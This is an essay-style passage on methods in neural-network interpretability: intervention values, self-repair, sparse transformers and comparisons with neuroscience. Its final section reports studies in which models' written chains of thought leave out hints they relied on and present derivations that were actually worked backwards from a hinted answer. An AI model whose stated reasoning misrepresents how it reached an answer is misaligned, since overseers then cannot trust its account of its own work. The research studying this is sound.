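A researcher intervening on a network can change exactly the numbers she chooses, but she still has to decide what to set them to. The usual options are zero, an average, random noise or the values from another input.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, describes a network in which one activation is positive when a string in a program opens with a double quotation mark and negative when it opens with a single one. If a researcher sets this activation to zero and the network no longer closes the string correctly, the network may need the activation, as her functional decomposition predicts, or later layers may have received a value that never occurred in training, since zero stands for neither kind of quotation mark. Copying the value from a prompt with the other quotation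 mark is safer because the network does produce that value, although its combination with the other activations may still be new.

Altering a network's activations can create unusual states, as brain damage does. In a network, researchers can at least check whether the altered state ever occurs naturally. Gao and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, which they call an imperfect measure of faithfulness. They think full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.

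Tests of a sketch are therefore less decisive than a researcher might expect with complete access to the network. But the problem is also a reason to have a sketch. A sketch specifies which difference between two prompts should matter, so she can choose natural prompts that differ only in that respect and swap values between them. Without a sketch, she has little to guide her choice of replacement value.

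### Location without wiring costs

Long connections in a brain take up space and use energy. One explanation for the brain's specialised regions is that evolution favoured modular designs because they use energy more efficiently. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* adds that the brain's learning rules may act more locally than those of artificial networks, which could also keep a function in one place.

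Unlike a brain, a transformer needs no extra wiring to connect distant layers. Whatever an early layer writes to the residual stream stays available, so a layer thirty layers later can read it as easily as the next one can. Training doesn't reward a network for keeping related neurons together. Language models do develop neurons that specialise in language or reasoning, but each specialised set can be scattered over many layers.

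The contrast with brains is a matter of degree. Recordings from mice show that many kinds of information can be read from neurons throughout the brain, even where that information may not affect behaviour. Researchers have also placed artificial networks in three-dimensional space to study how they organise their computations there. Networks may also limit something other than distance, such as the depth of a computation. *A Path Already Walked*, a workshop draft that reports no experiments, proposes testing whether trained transformers are efficient by a measure that penalises depth.

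Depth is the only kind of location that keeps a clear meaning in a transformer. While the network processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a sketch has the model find the repeated name before choosing an answer, information about which name is repeated has to appear first, in an earlier layer or at an earlier token. The useful thing to measure is therefore how early a swap starts to work.

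Transformers don't need to keep their wiring short, so a functional sketch is less useful for locating steps in them than in brains. Each box in the sketch is less likely to have its own region, though the steps themselves may be just as real.

### Damage that the network makes good

The strongest evidence neuroscientists get from brain damage is a double dissociation. For example, damage to region A impairs reading but not arithmetic, while damage to region B impairs arithmetic but not reading. A single dissociation is weaker evidence because both abilities may depend on the same process.

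This reasoning can fail because of self-repair, or the Hydra effect, in which other components take over when a researcher removes one. When Wang and colleagues ablated GPT-2's three name-mover heads, backup heads compensated, so the correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 5%.

Suppose a component contributes $c$ to the right answer's lead, and the others add $r$ when it is gone. Ablation then measures

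$$\text{drop}=c-r.$$

In GPT-2, the normal lead was 3.56, so the drop was about 0.18. If the three heads contributed 2 (an invented figure), other heads must have made up 1.82. The drop would be the same if the three heads contributed only 0.18 and nothing compensated for their loss.

Self-repair mainly casts doubt on findings of no effect. If removing a component ruins the answer, the component probably mattered, although the removal may instead have put the network in an unnatural state that caused the failure. The researcher learns little if removing it changes nothing. This weakens even a double dissociation, which relies on two findings of no effect. Region A, for example, might contribute to arithmetic even though removing it does no harm, because a backup takes over.

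Brains also recover from damage, but often over months and partly by relearning. GPT-2's backup heads respond within a single run, with no change to the weights, so testing immediately after the damage doesn't prevent compensation from affecting the result. *A Path Already Walked* suggests measuring redundancy directly, by checking whether the components that take over are more densely connected to one another than they would be in comparable random networks.

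*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* warns that self-repair can also defeat edits to a model. Self-repair makes a sketch harder to refute by ablation, because a researcher can always attribute the lack of an effect to a backup. Yet it also makes the sketch more useful for planning the experiment. If several heads could carry out the step "copy the remaining name", the researcher has a reason to remove them together, even though each looks unimportant when removed alone.

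### Training the same design again

Unlike neuroscientists, who have to study the brains that exist, interpretability researchers can retrain the same architecture with different initial weights or training data and see which parts of their proposed functional decomposition still apply.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, did this with small proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A transformer with about 416 million parameters was given a goal and what was already known, and had to write the next command. In the simplest tasks, it might have to prove "$p$ and $q$" from proofs of $p$ and of $q$. Harder tasks combined these steps. For example, to prove "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" without a proof of $r$, the model had to choose the left side and then prove it as before.

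The obvious decomposition of the combined task has two parts, one for each simple rule. If it is right, the circuit for the combined task should consist of components from the circuits for the simple tasks. Sheng and Fu measured the share of the combined circuit's components that were not in the simple circuits. They compared networks that had been prepared differently before reinforcement learning. The networks prepared on the full curriculum gained most on combined proofs, rising from 44% to 68% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 78% in another. In those networks, the share was 34% and 16%, respectively. In the other networks, which stayed much weaker, it was never above about 5%.

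Sheng and Fu then removed the extra components from one of the trained networks. Its accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while its accuracy on the simple tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. The functional decomposition apparently needs another function for combining the rules. However, this is a single dissociation, and the link between extra components and better performance is based on only two training conditions.

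Experiments of this kind make it easier to test how far a sketch generalises. They can show that it doesn't, as when some networks learned modular addition by multiplying and others by averaging. Even small neural circuits in brains can perform the same function with very different patterns of connections, so neuroscientists have met the same difficulty, but they can't rerun the history that produced a particular pattern.

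### Networks trained to be simple

Researchers can also change how a network is trained to make its circuits easier to trace. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

The researchers then took 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right quotation mark, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. When they instead removed only the circuit, performance collapsed, so backups seem to play a small part in these tasks.

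Three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, took about a day each to interpret by hand. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer detects the opening mark and its type, and a later attention head finds the mark and copies the type to the end. Most people would have sketched roughly the same steps in advance.

When closing a list, the model must write either one closing bracket or two, because Python lists can contain other lists. A programmer would keep a count, adding one for every opening bracket and subtracting one for every closing bracket. In the circuit Gao and colleagues describe, the model subtracts nothing. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

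If an opening bracket counts as 1 and any other token as 0, the average is 0.1 both for one bracket among 10 tokens and for two among 20. A model that relies on this average should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the model Gao and colleagues studied did. They also made it close a flat list twice by putting stray opening brackets in an earlier comment. Someone who assumed that the model used a counter to track nesting depth would not have predicted either mistake.

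### Whether the simple circuits carry over

These results matter most if ordinary models work similarly. Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, which we would expect if they average too. But long lists may be harder for other reasons, so this is weak evidence at best.

They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that the two models share a usable direction for each variable, but not that the dense model computes the variable in the same steps.

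Direct comparisons of circuits are less encouraging. Sheng and Fu compared a dense network with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, using a score that is 0 when two circuits share nothing and 1 when they are identical. For groups of connections, the score was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random selection. For attention heads, many of which tied for a place in the top ten, the score was 0.028 when ties were broken at random. Breaking every tie by the heads' arbitrary numbering, as the software did, had inflated the score to 0.666.

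Two dense networks with different starting weights might overlap just as little, so sparsity may not be the cause. The networks were also much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of different starting weights by taking an existing GPT-2 and training it further to use fewer links between tokens. The sparse model predicted text almost as well with only 0.22% of the links. On the task with John and Mary and another about years, it shared 40–50% of its most important heads with the original. On ordinary text, however, only 5–10% of the links matched, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads.

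Draye and colleagues didn't aim to preserve the original circuits, and they conclude that their training partly reorganises the computation. A researcher studying GPT-2 therefore can't assume that it works the same way as the sparse version. The sparse networks may be more reliable as a source of sketches. In the pair of proofs that Sheng and Fu show in detail, the dense and sparse networks followed the same broad path, from reading the relevant tokens to raising the score of the right command, but used different components.

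Gao and colleagues similarly suggest building sparse models as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and using the patterns found there to decide what to look for in the most capable models. This would make top-down search more useful, because the candidate flowcharts would come from networks rather than from people's intuitions. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. Dense models would also remain harder to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that one can explain many single weights in sparse transformers, but that the same isn't true of dense ones.

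### Predicting text instead of doing the task

GPT-2 was trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, not specifically to find indirect objects. Researchers defined the task with John and Mary to describe a small part of what it learned. Even if a step seems essential to a task, the model needs it only if the training text requires it. For example, averaging brackets presumably works well enough on ordinary code, where few lists are very long and few comments contain stray brackets.

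*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* shows how differences between artificial networks and brains can mislead people about the capacity itself. Some image models, for example, rely more on texture than on shape. We can describe such a network as sharing human vision's goal of recognising objects but using a different method, or as having a different goal, recognising objects by their texture. Both descriptions fit the facts, but a researcher who starts by decomposing "recognise a shape" will be analysing something that the network may hardly do.

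The review therefore recommends careful tests of behaviour before anyone looks for an algorithm. Testing the list-closing model on a few dozen long lists and odd comments would have taken almost no effort, and would have cast doubt on a sketch that included a counter without any need to examine the network's internals.

Researchers know what an artificial network's training rewards, but they can't look up the objective that shaped a brain. Developers can also search the training text to see which shortcuts would have worked. For models that later learn from rewards for correct answers, the named task may be closer to what training demands. Even so, any gap between the two makes a functional decomposition based on the task's name less useful, because more access to the network doesn't help if the decomposition describes the wrong capacity.

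### Steps that a model writes down

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some of the flowchart's steps may therefore take place in text that anyone can read and edit.

In hard enough problems, some of it has to. While a transformer works on one token, information can't travel from a later layer back to an earlier one, except by becoming a written token that the model reads on its next run. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate how much a model can compute between written tokens. They count the longest chain of simple operations, each of which combines at most two numbers. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because one can add them in pairs and then add the results. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, reading $T$ tokens, the depth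 is at most

$$11322+20\log_2 T.$$

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the bound on the longest chain of calculation the model can do without writing, and the bound for the longest text it accepts is 11,662. Any calculation that needs a longer chain must pass through the text. Most tasks that researchers have sketched need far shorter chains, so a model could do them without writing anything. The bound also depends on the design, and a model that passed its internal state straight back to its first layer, without turning it into words, could do much more calculation without writing.

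Even when a model writes its steps down, they may not be the ones that lead to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this. In one experiment, researchers put an answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that seemed to arrive at 4, but its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to choose an intermediate value. The paper also cites a warning that tests with hints can exaggerate the problem, because a model's written steps may reflect its use of a hint without mentioning it.

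Models also correct mistakes silently. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter. A flowchart copied from the model's text would have an arrow from the written length to the perimeter, but the 13 must have come from somewhere else.

People are poor at spotting which steps in a model's written reasoning affect later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3 on school mathematics problems. They then had the model rewrite a later sentence, always choosing the most likely next token to remove randomness. They counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if its meaning changed. They also showed 80 people a sentence and four earlier ones,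 exactly one of which it depended on. The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the answer they agreed on was right about 40% of the time.

In one example, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" and not on the sentence that stated the distance. The distance was also in the question, so the model could still find it there. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its explanation differently. The experiment shows what determines the next sentence, which isn't always what determines the answer.

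Written reasoning therefore makes sketches easier to draw and to test, but a sketch copied from the text is still a guess. A researcher could test one for the triangle by changing the written length from 13 to 16 and letting the model continue. If the perimeter changes from 30 to 33, the model is using the written length to calculate it. If the perimeter stays at 30, the model is getting it from another source, which she has to look for in the activations.
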